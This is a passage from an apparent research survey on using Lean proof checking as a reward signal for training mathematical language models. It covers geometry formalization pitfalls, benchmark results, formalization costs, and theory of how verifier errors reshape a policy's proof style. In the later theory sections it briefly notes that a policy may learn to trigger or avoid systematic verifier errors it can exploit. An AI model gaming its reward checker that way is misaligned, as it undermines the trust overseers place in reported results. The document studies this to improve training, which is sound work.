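
In a classical geometry proof, the reader takes many facts from the diagram, such as the order of points on a line or which side of a line a point is on. In Lean, each of these facts must be a hypothesis or have a proof. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "D lies on BC", which could mean that D is anywhere on the line, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between B and C. All three versions compile, but they give different theorems. The team also wrote its own definition of a convex quadrilateral, which requires the oriented angles at the four corners to have the same sign.

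Degenerate cases also cause trouble because Mathlib's definitions usually still assign them a value. For example, Mathlib sets angle ABC to 90° when A = B. If a formalization omits a condition that excludes such a case, Lean reports no error, even though the resulting theorem may be false.

The Lean statement of a 2007 IMO problem about a parallelogram ABCD omitted the condition that A, B and C do not lie on one line. The prover found a counterexample in which all four corners lie on a line and B and C are the same point. After experts added the missing condition, the prover proved the theorem.

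Such mistakes are common even after careful review. Three experts judged 157 of 200 machine-written geometry statements faithful, by majority vote, but the prover then refuted 22 (14%) of them. The prover also proved 29 of 43 past IMO problems as translated and refuted the other 14, then proved all 14 after repairs. A reward pipeline that used one of the refuted statements would reject every correct solution to that problem, and neither a better prover nor more attempts would help.

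#### A short angle chase

A theorem in *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that angles themselves are a problem. Two circles with centers $O_1$ and $O_2$ meet at K and B. A line through B meets the first circle again at A and the second at C. The claim is that triangles $KO_1O_2$ and $KAC$ are similar.

The usual proof takes a few lines. The inscribed angle $\angle KAB$ is half the central angle $\angle KO_1B$, and the line of centers bisects that central angle, so $\angle KAC = \angle KAB = \angle KO_1O_2$. The same argument at C gives a second pair of equal angles, so the triangles are similar.

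The equalities in the proof depend on the diagram. Let $O_1=(-1,0)$, $O_2=(1,0)$, $K=(0,1)$ and $B=(0,-1)$. If the line through $B$ is horizontal, $B lies between $A$ and $C$, and all three angles at $A$ and $O_1$ are 45°. If the line has slope 2, $A$ lies between $B$ and $C$, and $\angle KAB$ is 135°, so both equalities are false. The theorem still holds because the errors cancel and $\angle KAC$ is still 45°.

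As Song and colleagues observe, informal proofs usually treat only one such diagram, but a proof in Lean has to cover them all. To state and use the main idea in Lean, an author needs:

- the circles and the line, with conditions that keep A and C away from both K and B
- a choice between ordinary angles and oriented angles, which have a sign
- the inscribed angle theorem for that kind of angle
- a proof that the line of centers bisects $\angle KO_1B$
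- a criterion for similar triangles that accepts the resulting equalities

Mathlib has the inscribed angle theorem for oriented angles. The central angle equals twice the inscribed angle up to full turns, and this determines the inscribed angle only up to a half turn. With slope 2, the oriented versions of $\angle KAB$ and $\angle KO_1O_2$ are +135° and −45°, which differ by a half turn, so one statement covers both diagrams. But the informal proof uses ordinary angles, and translating the oriented result back to them takes extra lemmas or a split into cases.

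#### Separate engines, and a return to Mathlib

Developers of the strongest provers initially handled geometry outside Lean. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) came with a separate geometry program, Seed-Geometry, because Lean did not support the subject well enough. Seed-Geometry describes figures in its own language of ruler-and-compass steps and applies its rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. If the goal is still unproved, a language model suggests extra points or lines. Once a person had entered the 2025 IMO geometry problem, the program solved it in two seconds. Google DeepMind divided the work similarly at the 2024 IMO, where AlphaProof solved three non-geometry problems and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

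Other projects built their own geometry systems inside Lean. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) added a separate system of axioms to supply facts that a reader would take from the diagram. Song and colleagues extended this work with 52 definitions and 260 theorems, and used an external solver to handle routine cases. These additions make it possible to write an angle chase much as a person would, but a pipeline that loads only Mathlib doesn't have them.

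In 2026, geometry work returned to standard Mathlib. *Euclean* (2026) translated about 178,000 geometry problems into Mathlib statements so that general provers could train on them. Shen and colleagues went further and proved theorems in Mathlib. Their prover plans a geometric argument, then turns selected steps into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates. An external algebra program finds the required combination of equations, and Lean checks it.

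LEAP solved 16.7% of the easier geometry problems in its olympiad set and 12.5% of the harder ones, apparently one problem in each group. Two months later, Shen and colleagues proved 12 of the same 14 problems and refuted the other two, whose statements lacked a condition. On the 200 machine-written statements, their prover succeeded 67 times with one language model and 145 times with a stronger one.

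The prover relies heavily on coordinates. In a test on 231 statements with the weaker model, it found 73 proofs. It found 29 without the outside algebra program, and 19 without the conversion to polynomials as well. This reliance on coordinates is not a problem in design (a), which never checks the policy's own argument, but in design (b) an angle chase might still fail even though Lean can now prove the theorem.

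### What a low score leaves open

When a model scores 25% in hard combinatorics, the 75% it misses includes problems that it cannot solve in any language, so 75% is not the false-negative rate. *ComBench* (2026) notes that no model received credit for the last problem of the 2025 IMO, a combinatorics problem, even for solutions in ordinary language. Seed-Prover 1.5 also failed to solve it in Lean.

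A fairer comparison needs informal and formal results on the same problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues report that strong language models find the right answer to more than 80% of competition problems, while formal provers succeed less than 10% of the time on the same problems. Part of that gap exists because finding a right answer requires much less than writing a proof.

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, using 778 textbook exercises in applied mathematics, on optimization and numerical methods. The models solved 70.0% to 83.8% of the exercises informally in one attempt, but without compiler feedback, none produced valid Lean proofs for more than 19.7%, even with 32 attempts. Each model therefore lacked a Lean proof for at least 72% of the exercises it had solved informally.

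Two agent systems then proved 62.5% and 71.5% of a random sample of 200 exercises, with up to eight hours per exercise. The statements were no easier, so most of the earlier gap reflected how the models wrote and repaired Lean. Library problems still contributed to about half of the agents' failures, and about 69% involved failing to manage a long proof, with some failures having several causes. The systems wrote new Lean proofs from given formal statements, and nobody translated the informal solutions, so even these figures are not false-negative rates.

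Benchmarks can also make Lean look better than it would be in a reward pipeline, because their designers leave out what Lean cannot handle. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) built *FormalProofBench* from 200 graduate-level problems that could be both stated and proved with current Mathlib. The listed subjects range from real analysis to logic but do not include combinatorics or classical geometry. The best model solved 33.5% of the problems in the first tests. By October 29, 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), showed four models at 100%. The best agents can now evidently prove graduate-level theorems when the library supports them, but the scores don't measure performance on topics that the selection excluded.

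Long and colleagues also selected their exercises strictly. Only 54.3% of the candidates passed the first review, and the rest often failed because they depended on material elsewhere in the textbook that the pipeline could not recover. Reviewers also checked the Lean statements for the exercises that passed. A reward pipeline, by contrast, has to produce its own Lean statement for every problem, and this step often fails in geometry. Across seven models, Shen and colleagues found that a single direct translation of a geometry problem type-checked only 37% of the time. Their method, which uses a simpler intermediate language and several rounds of repair, raised this to 97%.

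A model that does well on a benchmark may also be too expensive to use for computing rewards. The cheapest model with a perfect ProofBench score took about six minutes and $0.56 per problem. A training step with 128 problems and eight different proofs of each would require 1,024 such checks, or about $570, so a team training a model would probably choose a cheaper and weaker prover.

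## Formalization case studies: translator skill, proof style and cost

Cheaper provers fail more often, and their failures are spread unevenly across proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can need very different amounts of work before Lean accepts them, mostly because their authors left out different details, often with good reason.

### What a good informal proof leaves out

Mathematicians write for readers who can fill in steps themselves. The table shows seven ways a correct proof relies on such a reader. The "similarly" example comes from a proof that *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) translated into Lean. The others are stock phrases.

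| Feature | Example | What Lean needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Without loss of generality" | "Without loss of generality, $a \le b$." | A proof that the case $b \le a$ follows from the case $a \le b$ |
| "Similarly" | "$x^5$ is negative. Similarly, $x^4$ is positive." | A second proof, from a different lemma |
| A picture | "The graph starts below the axis and ends above it, so it crosses it." | Continuity, the signs at both ends and the intermediate value theorem |
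| Loose asymptotic notation | "Each of the $n$ terms is $O(1)$, so the sum is $O(n)$." | One constant that bounds all the terms |
| A process | "Delete an edge from a cycle and repeat until no cycle is left." | An induction on the number of edges, with a proof that the graph stays connected |
| Identified objects | "Regard a polynomial in $x$ and $y$ as a polynomial in $y$." | An explicit isomorphism, and lemmas that carry each property across it |
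| An omitted routine step | "Dividing by $x-1$ gives the result." | A proof that $x \ne 1$ |

These arguments take very different amounts of work to formalize. Mathlib's `wlog` tactic sets up the symmetry argument, often leaving only a line or two to write. A process takes more thought, because the formalizer has to find a quantity that shrinks at every step and state everything the process preserves, and the author may have written down neither. Identified objects are probably the most tedious, since a mathematician can treat two objects as one for the rest of a paper, while the Lean author has to convert between them every time.

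In the ProofFlow example, $x$ is negative. The informal proof says that $x^5$, $7x^3$ and $5x$ are negative because the powers are odd, and that "similarly" $x^4$, $x^2$ and 8 are positive because the powers are even. A reader sees one idea used twice. In Lean the two halves have opposite conclusions and rest on different lemmas, so proving one hardly helps with the other. (The number 8 is positive for no reason connected with $x$, which no reader minds.)

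Some of these demands catch real mistakes. If the $k$-th term of a sum is $k$, then each term is a constant and therefore $O(1)$, but the first $n$ terms add up to $n(n+1)/2$, which is not $O(n)$. The phrase in the table is correct when one constant bounds every term, and Lean requires the author to state that condition explicitly.

At other times the notation hides honest work. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes a formalization of new bounds on Ramsey numbers by the mathematician Domagoj Bradač. The Ramsey number $r(s,k)$ is the smallest $n$ such that every graph on $n$ vertices contains $s$ vertices that are all adjacent or $k$ vertices of which no two are adjacent. Bradač's main theorem says that for every $s \ge 4$ there is a constant $c_s > 0$ with

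$$r(s,k) \;\ge\; c_s\,\frac{k^{s-2}}{(\log k)^{2s-6}} \qquad \text{for all } k \ge 2.$$

An informal proof of such a bound can treat only large $k$ and leave the reader to shrink the constant until the bound also holds for the finitely many small values. The Lean version needed one lemma for large $k$ and another for the remaining range. The last recorded step of the formalization added another numerical lemma of this kind, for a related bound.

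Jana and colleagues (AIProver) point out that informal theorem statements often leave out assumptions too, such as a ring being commutative or a set being nonempty, and that a model can fill in the wrong one without any sign of the error. Unstated types also caused some of LeanSide's wrong rejections. Translating from Lean into English is much more reliable because a formal text already contains every hypothesis.

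### How much longer the formal version is

Few sources give the length of both the informal and the formal proof, but the ratios one can calculate differ by a factor of several thousand. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives figures for two recent counterexamples in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). The figures for Fermat's Last Theorem come from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, and those for a typical Mathlib theorem are medians from AIProver's training data. Where a source counts words instead of pages, the last column assumes 400 words per page.

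| Mathematics | Informal text | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical Mathlib theorem and proof | 223 words | 9 | 16 |
| Counterexample to a question of Grothendieck | 12 pages | 1,076 | 90 |
| Bradač's Ramsey bounds | 3,700 words | 12,854 | 1,400 |
| Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | over 100 pages | 1.2 million | under 12,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million | 100,000 |

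These ratios mostly reflect how much of the necessary theory Mathlib already had. A Mathlib proof is short because it cites other Mathlib lemmas, and its English version is long because the model that wrote it spelled out the definitions. At the other extreme, Andrew Wiles's 129 pages cite decades of research that the formalization had to include. (It also followed a later exposition of the proof, and about 2.5 million of its lines are generated boilerplate.)

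The formalization of Bradač's paper shows the expansion most clearly, because Pegden's system wrote out the argument in English before or alongside the Lean code. The paper has about 3,700 words without its introduction and bibliography. The English proofs came to 15,196 words, about four times as many, with 0.85 lines of Lean for each of those words. Much of the growth therefore came from ordinary mathematical detail that the paper had skipped, rather than from Lean's syntax.

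The length of an informal proof is thus a poor guide to how much work a reward pipeline needs to formalize it. A half-page proof that cites a deep theorem can require far more Lean code than five pages of calculation.

### Translators that receive a proof

Jana and colleagues tested ProofBridge on 244 problems, mostly from competitions, each with a written proof. Given 32 attempts per problem, it produced Lean code that compiled for 95.5% of the problems, but code that also stated the right theorem for only 62.7%. To check the theorem, the team had a model search for a Lean proof that the new statement was equivalent to a reference version. That search can fail on a correct statement, so the true figure may be a little higher. The score was above 85% in number theory but only about 35% on the contest problems. With a single attempt, the code compiled for 32.8% of the problems and passed both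 tests for 16.4%.

Getting more Lean code to compile doesn't always make the translations more accurate. With five random Lean proofs as examples, the small model underlying ProofBridge produced code that compiled for 93.9% of problems, up from 75.0%, but the share with the right theorem fell from 40.2% to 31.6%.

AIProver was tested on harder material, 771 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and from a research-level textbook on bounded arithmetic. The median proof has 708 words. AIProver is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as the Lean compiler. In four attempts per problem, its output compiled for 94.8% of problems and was a complete proof of the right theorem for 36.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, reached 92.2% and 41.9% by itself. When Claude Code planned the work and left the Lean proofs to AIProver, the figures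 rose to 100% and 79.8%.

With all three systems, most failed translations compiled but stated the wrong thing. The combined system did better in algebra (95.0%) and number theory (92.0%) than in logic and foundations (70.7%). Two language models each made up to two comparisons, and a single negative result was enough to fail a translation, so some of the failed translations may be correct.

Neither test measures how often the Lean proof followed the argument it came from. ProofBridge's evaluation compares only the theorems, and AIProver's test scores and training reward both leave out faithfulness to the argument. The closest the reward comes is a deduction of at most 0.10 for a proof whose length differs from the reference's, on the reasoning that a far shorter proof usually relies on heavy automation.

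Cabral and colleagues did measure it, on 184 undergraduate theorems with proofs. Their system, ProofFlow, first works out which earlier steps each step of the proof depends on. It then turns each step into a Lean lemma that has access only to those earlier steps, and a prover tries to prove the lemmas. For a proof with $n$ steps, the score is

$$\text{ProofScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, c_i\, d_i ,$$

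where $f_i$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the lemma matches the informal step, $c_i$ is 1 if the lemma and its proof compile and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is 1 if the step uses the same earlier steps as the original and 0 otherwise.

ProofFlow scored 0.545, while a prover that translated each proof in a single pass scored 0.279. But the single-pass translations compiled for 57.1% of the proofs, while every ProofFlow step passed for only 37.5%. A reward that required every ProofFlow step to pass would therefore have rejected 62.5% of these textbook-level proofs, nearly all of them presumably correct. The provers date from 2025 and newer ones would do better, but a translator that has to follow the original argument can't switch to an easier one.

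That freedom makes a visible difference. When Cabral and colleagues let each lemma use any earlier step, the score fell to 0.417. In a proof that odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8, this version proved one step directly from the opening line and left the step in between unused. (The comparison favors the stricter version somewhat, because its design guarantees that $d_i = 1$.)

ProofFlow also classifies its failures. Of 1,737 steps, 53.3% succeeded. In 38.9%, the Lean statement matched the informal step poorly or didn't compile, and in 5.6% the prover could neither prove nor disprove a good statement. In the remaining 2.2%, the prover proved the negation, which points to an error or ambiguity in the informal step. Translation thus caused about five in six of the failures.

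### When formalization fails, is the proof at fault?

Pegden defines a rigorous proof as one in which elaborating any step to any level of detail is routine. If that is right, formalizing a rigorous proof may be tedious, but it should always be clear how to proceed, and general-purpose models should already be able to do it on a modest budget.

His system, Trellis, builds this idea into its rules. It stores the proof as a network of statements, each in both English and Lean. An agent working on a statement may either prove it in Lean or add smaller statements that lead to it. Other agents check that each new statement plays a part in the paper's argument and doesn't merely reword an existing one, and that the English and Lean versions agree. The rule against rewording came from an earlier experiment, in which agents spent about 150 cycles renaming and repackaging the same unproved assumption.

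Trellis formalized five main theorems from Bradač's paper in 140 cycles over about two days and finished three days after the paper appeared. The network grew from 48 statements and definitions to 156. The run used 35% of the weekly allowance of one ChatGPT Pro subscription. An earlier run on another Ramsey theory paper took two weeks while the software was still changing, and a person had to direct the final repairs.

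If Pegden's definition is right, any rigorous proof can be formalized with enough effort. But nobody can say in advance how much effort is enough, so a proof that has not been formalized after a given amount may still be rigorous. The Bradač run completed no milestones between cycles 80 and 101, roughly seven hours at its average pace. Anyone who gave up after six hours without a milestone would have recorded a failure on a correct proof. Trellis called in another agent, which studied the stalled part and wrote a recovery plan.

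A rejection is stronger evidence that a proof is flawed when the pipeline has high recall, meaning that it accepts most correct proofs. Suppose that half of a batch of proofs are correct and that a pipeline rejects all the flawed ones. If it accepts 37.5% of the correct proofs, as ProofFlow did if all its test proofs were correct, then 38% of its rejections are wrong. If it accepts 98% of the correct proofs, only 2% of its rejections are wrong. A failure is decent evidence of a gap if a strong agent worked on the proof for two days, but weak evidence if a small model worked on it for a minute.

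A disproof is much better evidence of an error in an informal argument than a failed formalization is. Buzzard once gave a formalization company a model-written exposition that he had read through himself, and its system returned an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. He was struck that it had not simply reported trouble following the argument. Trellis also allows for flawed papers by letting an agent depart from the printed argument if it writes down the change, shows where the proof rejoins the original, and gets another agent's approval. The Bradač run never needed to depart from the paper in this way.

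Pegden's definition also does not specify how far down the elaboration has to go. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture depends on a number theory theorem whose proof is more than 100 pages long. Less than a week after the counterexample appeared, a company had formalized the argument with that theorem as an assumption. A proof from the axioms alone came a month later, after a model from OpenAI had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Readers would not call the original argument unrigorous for citing a known theorem, but a pipeline that requires a proof from the axioms would need all of that work done before it could accept the argument.

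Both formalizations Pegden presents are in Ramsey theory, and he accepts that the method depends on suitable libraries. They show that some recent research can be formalized on a modest budget, but two successes do not show that every rigorous proof can be.

### What large budgets bought in 2026

The largest projects of 2026 suggest that, for well-understood mathematics, filling gaps in Mathlib now mainly requires money and time. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August, using dozens of agents and only occasional human instructions about what to do next. Where Mathlib lacked a theory, the agents wrote it. Buzzard holds a five-year grant for the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The 1.2 million lines behind the Erdős counterexample also contain proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory. In the Xena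 Project post, Buzzard writes that formalizing this theory seemed like a fantasy in 2025 and that he now regards large machine-written developments of mathematics as inevitable.

Skill still mattered, though much of it was skill at organizing the work. The first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a shared graph of statements and described each one in ordinary language, so that they could find and reuse one another's results.

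The effort was hard to predict, even for the agents doing the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that on the fifth morning the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks to finish formalizing a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they were done that evening. A reward pipeline with a fixed time limit depends on a similar estimate for every proof it receives.

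The agents could also change the argument when it gave them trouble. On the same day, one that was stuck on a step about line bundles switched from sheaf theory to an algebraic argument. This was sensible, since the aim was to prove the theorem. A formalizer in design (b) that had to follow a policy's sheaf-theoretic proof would have had to keep trying that approach or report a failure.

The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. Anthropic used an internal model and doesn't give a cost. The output alone would cost about $150,000 at $25 per million tokens, the list price Jana and colleagues give for Claude Opus 5.

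Smaller projects take much less time and money. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days with three personal subscriptions. In July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page, model-written counterexample to a question that Grothendieck had posed 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a formal version, which Claude Fable produced within about four hours. He needed less than five minutes to compile the file and confirm that the theorem was stated correctly, because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

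More computing doesn't remove that last check. In the Bradač run, a person had to approve five theorem statements and the four definitions they depend on. The problems in a training set are known in advance, so a training team could have people approve each formal statement once and reuse it for every rollout. Faithfulness to the argument would still have to be checked for each rollout, because each one contains a new argument.

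### What one training step would cost

The training step discussed earlier, with 128 problems and 1,024 responses, would take 4,096 agent-hours if each response needed four hours of work by one agent, as Buzzard's example suggests for a 12-page argument. With 1,024 agents in parallel, the step would still last four hours, and 500 such steps would take 83 days. The table applies the same multiplication to other systems.

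| Work on each response | Time per response | Agent-hours for 1,024 responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| One equivalence check in AIProver's training, at its time limit | 30 seconds | 9 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), one attempt at a research-level proof | 94 seconds | 27 |
| Claude Code with a set of Lean tools, one attempt | 432 seconds | 123 |
| ProofFlow on an undergraduate proof | 31.8 minutes | 543 |
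| The 12-page counterexample | 4 hours | 4,096 |
| Trellis on Bradač's paper | about 2 days | about 49,000 |

The 30 seconds is the limit Jana and colleagues set for each attempt to prove two statements equivalent when scoring rollouts during training. They halved the usual limit to save time, although their steps had only 256 rollouts. Four hours is 480 times as long as the 30-second limit. The times in the other rows depend on hardware and problem difficulty, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

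Prices lead to the same conclusion. Claude Code with AIProver cost $1.55 per attempt and succeeded on 79.8% of problems when allowed four attempts at each. Four attempts on each of 1,024 responses would cost about $6,300 per step, or more than $3 million over 500 steps, and the pipeline would still fail on about a fifth of the proofs if they were as hard as the test set. Most policies in training write much shorter proofs than these, and prices will probably keep falling, but the proofs that a cheaper system fails to formalize will tend to be those that need the most elaboration.

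A team could feasibly use the slow method on a small sample. Ten rejected responses at four hours each take 40 agent-hours, about 1% of the time needed to treat a whole step this way. Each success would be a confirmed false negative, provided someone checked that the Lean proof followed the original argument and did not repair it.

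## Theory: what uneven rejection does to a policy

The effect of false negatives on the policy depends on which correct proofs the pipeline tends to reject. If it rejects three in ten at random, training mostly takes longer. If it rejects most proofs of one style and few of another, the policy's style of proof may change. The mathematical theory is fairly complete for random rejection but not yet for uneven rejection, where some short calculations still give the likely direction and rough size of the change.

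### When every correct proof runs the same risk

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a verifier that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe the verifier: its false-negative rate $\delta_{FN}$ and its false-positive rate $\delta_{FP}$, the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Together they give Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of diagnostic tests:

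$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}.$$

$J$ is recall minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, a coin flip has $J = 0$, and a verifier that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative $J$.

Recall and precision alone don't determine $J$, because the false-positive rate also depends on the number of wrong responses. If JURY-RL's test had contained equal numbers of right and wrong responses, its published figures would imply a higher $J$ for the Lean pipeline (about 0.72) than for the language-model judge (about 0.66), despite Lean's lower recall.

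Let $p$ be the share of wrong responses to a problem. A correct response earns an average reward of $1-\delta_{FN}$ and a wrong one earns $\delta_{FP}$, so the difference is exactly $J$. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the difference in average advantage $J/\sigma$. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong way to respond, Rad and colleagues obtain this law of motion:

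$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2, \qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the average reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the share of wrong responses falls toward zero if $J$ is positive, stays constant if $J$ is zero, and rises toward one if $J$ is negative.

A verifier with uniform errors and a positive $J$ therefore leads the policy to the same end point as a perfect verifier, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and the results of their experiments with injected noise are broadly consistent with it. This is reassuring for Lean pipelines with few false positives, because a pipeline that rejected 70% of correct proofs and accepted no wrong ones would still have $J = 0.3$.

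The delay grows as the policy improves. Suppose the verifier rejects 30% of correct responses, close to the rate derived earlier for LeanPRM, and accepts no wrong ones. Under the law of motion, learning runs at 73% of its speed with a perfect verifier when half the responses are wrong, but at only 32% when 5% are wrong. The paper gives the formula but not these two figures. With a perfect verifier, rewards on a nearly solved problem hardly vary, and dividing by their small spread magnifies the penalty on the few wrong responses. False negatives keep the spread large, so the division doesn't magnify the penalty.

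The result rests on several assumptions:

- For each problem, the policy chooses among a fixed set of reasoning modes, such as recurring solution paths, and each problem is a separate learning task.
- All correct modes have the same chance of acceptance, and so do all wrong modes.
- The training steps are small, and the equations describe the average update. Groups of eight add random drift.
- The policy already solves the problem some of the time. If it never does, it has no success to reinforce.
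- The training objective has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Dropping the last assumption weakens the conclusion. Rad and colleagues find that, with such a penalty, the share of wrong responses settles at a value above zero that depends on $J$. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the penalty is present. But the second assumption matters most for proof style, because it is the one Lean pipelines are most likely to violate.

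### One correct style can win without any bias

Even a verifier that treats all correct modes alike can reduce their variety. Let $y_j$ be mode $j$'s share of the correct responses. In Rad and colleagues' model it changes as

$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = \kappa\, y_j\Big(y_j - \sum_k y_k^2\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is positive whenever $J$ is. With two modes at 80% and 20%, the sum of squares is 0.68, so the first mode grows and the second shrinks. The policy samples the common mode more often, so that mode also collects more of the reinforcement. In the long run the mode that started out most common takes over completely, unless several tied for first place.

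The effect is large well before the long run. Suppose half the responses to a problem are wrong, all in the same way, and the correct ones are split 4:1 between two styles. The paper does not work through this case, but solving the model's equations for it gives a split of about 30:1 by the time only 1% of responses are wrong. This figure is the same for every positive $J$, because uniform errors slow the shift between styles and the decline in wrong responses equally.

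Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion for plain policy-gradient training. They correct for the effect by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group. It is unclear how general the effect is, since Rad and colleagues note in a footnote that it disappears under the natural gradient, a form of the update that compensates for the imbalance in sampling.

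If a policy trained with a Lean reward comes to use coordinates more often than classical geometry, the reward may have caused the shift, or training may have amplified a slight initial bias toward coordinates. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison run from the same initial model, with a reward that accepts both styles equally.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the problem or on other features of the response. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic ones can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

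Most Lean pipelines probably make both kinds of error. LeanSide's trouble with unusual solution routes and Mathlib's missing definitions are systematic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where errors persist on particular tasks because the same faulty tests check every response.

Youden's index, $J$, averages over these differences between proof styles. Suppose a fifth of correct proofs are in a rare style and the rest are in a common one. A pipeline that accepts 90% of the rare style and 60% of the common one has the same $J$ as a pipeline that accepts 66% of each. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues warn that $J$ does not predict the outcome of training when errors are systematic. Gupta and Joshi add that there is a theory of random errors, but not yet one for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit.

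### Two styles with different acceptance rates

A simple calculation can still give a sense of scale. Suppose a problem has two correct proof styles, and the pipeline accepts each proof in style A with probability $a$ and each proof in style B with probability $b$. Many training methods maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

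Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the original model. The KL divergence measures how far their distributions of responses differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives

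$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to compare any two responses. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same if their rewards are equal, and otherwise changes by a factor exponential in the difference between the rewards.

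Applying the solution to proof styles goes beyond both papers. The objective contains only expected rewards, so if the verdict on each proof is random, every proof in style A counts as having reward $a$ and every proof in style B as having reward $b$. The constant cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(a-b)/\beta}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^3$, or about 20. A model that originally wrote one proof in style A for every four in style B would end up writing about five for every one. The share of correct proofs that the pipeline accepts would rise from 66% to 85%, although neither Lean nor the formalizer had improved. A team that tracked only this share might conclude that its false-negative problem was going away on its own.

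The table shows the factor for other values. The middle row matches the two invented proofs about $n^3-n$, with acceptance rates of 75% and 60%.

| Difference in acceptance, $a-b$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 43 |
| 0.30 | 1.3 | 20 | 1,800 |

In practice $\beta$ is often at the low end or below it. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training methods for mathematical reasoning, treats 0.04 as strong regularization. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of weak regularization, and Rad and colleagues trained with no penalty. At such values, a difference of a few percentage points in acceptance would make one style dominant at the optimum.

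The same formula applies to right and wrong responses. With random errors, their average rewards differ by $J$, so training multiplies the ratio of right to wrong responses by $e^{J/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts at 50% ends with 0.09% wrong responses if $J$ is 0.7, and with 0.005% if $J$ is 1. The loss of accuracy is negligible here, while a difference of 0.3 between two styles reverses the model's preference. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore be a poor way to detect a change in style.

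### Why the factor of 20 is not a forecast

The calculation treats the verdict on each proof as random. Suppose instead that the verdict depends entirely on the text, and that 90% of the proofs in style A and 60% of those in style B always pass, while the rest never do. The ideal policy then keeps the passing proofs in each style and drops the rest. The ratio of A to B rises only by a factor of about $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, from 1:4 to 1.5:4.

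Which figure is closer depends on what the policy can learn. If proofs in style B fail because of a phrase that the policy can easily avoid, it can keep the style and change the phrase. If it can't tell which style B proofs will fail, or if the failures are random, the factor of 20 applies and the policy can increase its reward only by switching styles. This reasoning also goes beyond the published results, and it suggests that small, learnable quirks in a formalizer do less to change a policy's proof style than a weak prover does.

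A real run also stops before it reaches the optimum, and it may not head straight there. Under plain policy-gradient training, Sinha and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A(a-\bar r) - p_B(b-\bar r),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now shares of all responses and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose that half the responses are wrong and earn nothing, 10% are correct in style A and 40% are correct in style B, with the same acceptance rates as before. The average reward is 0.33, and the right-hand side is $0.057 - 0.108$, which is negative. Style B gains on style A, even though the pipeline rejects it more often, because the policy samples it four times as often.

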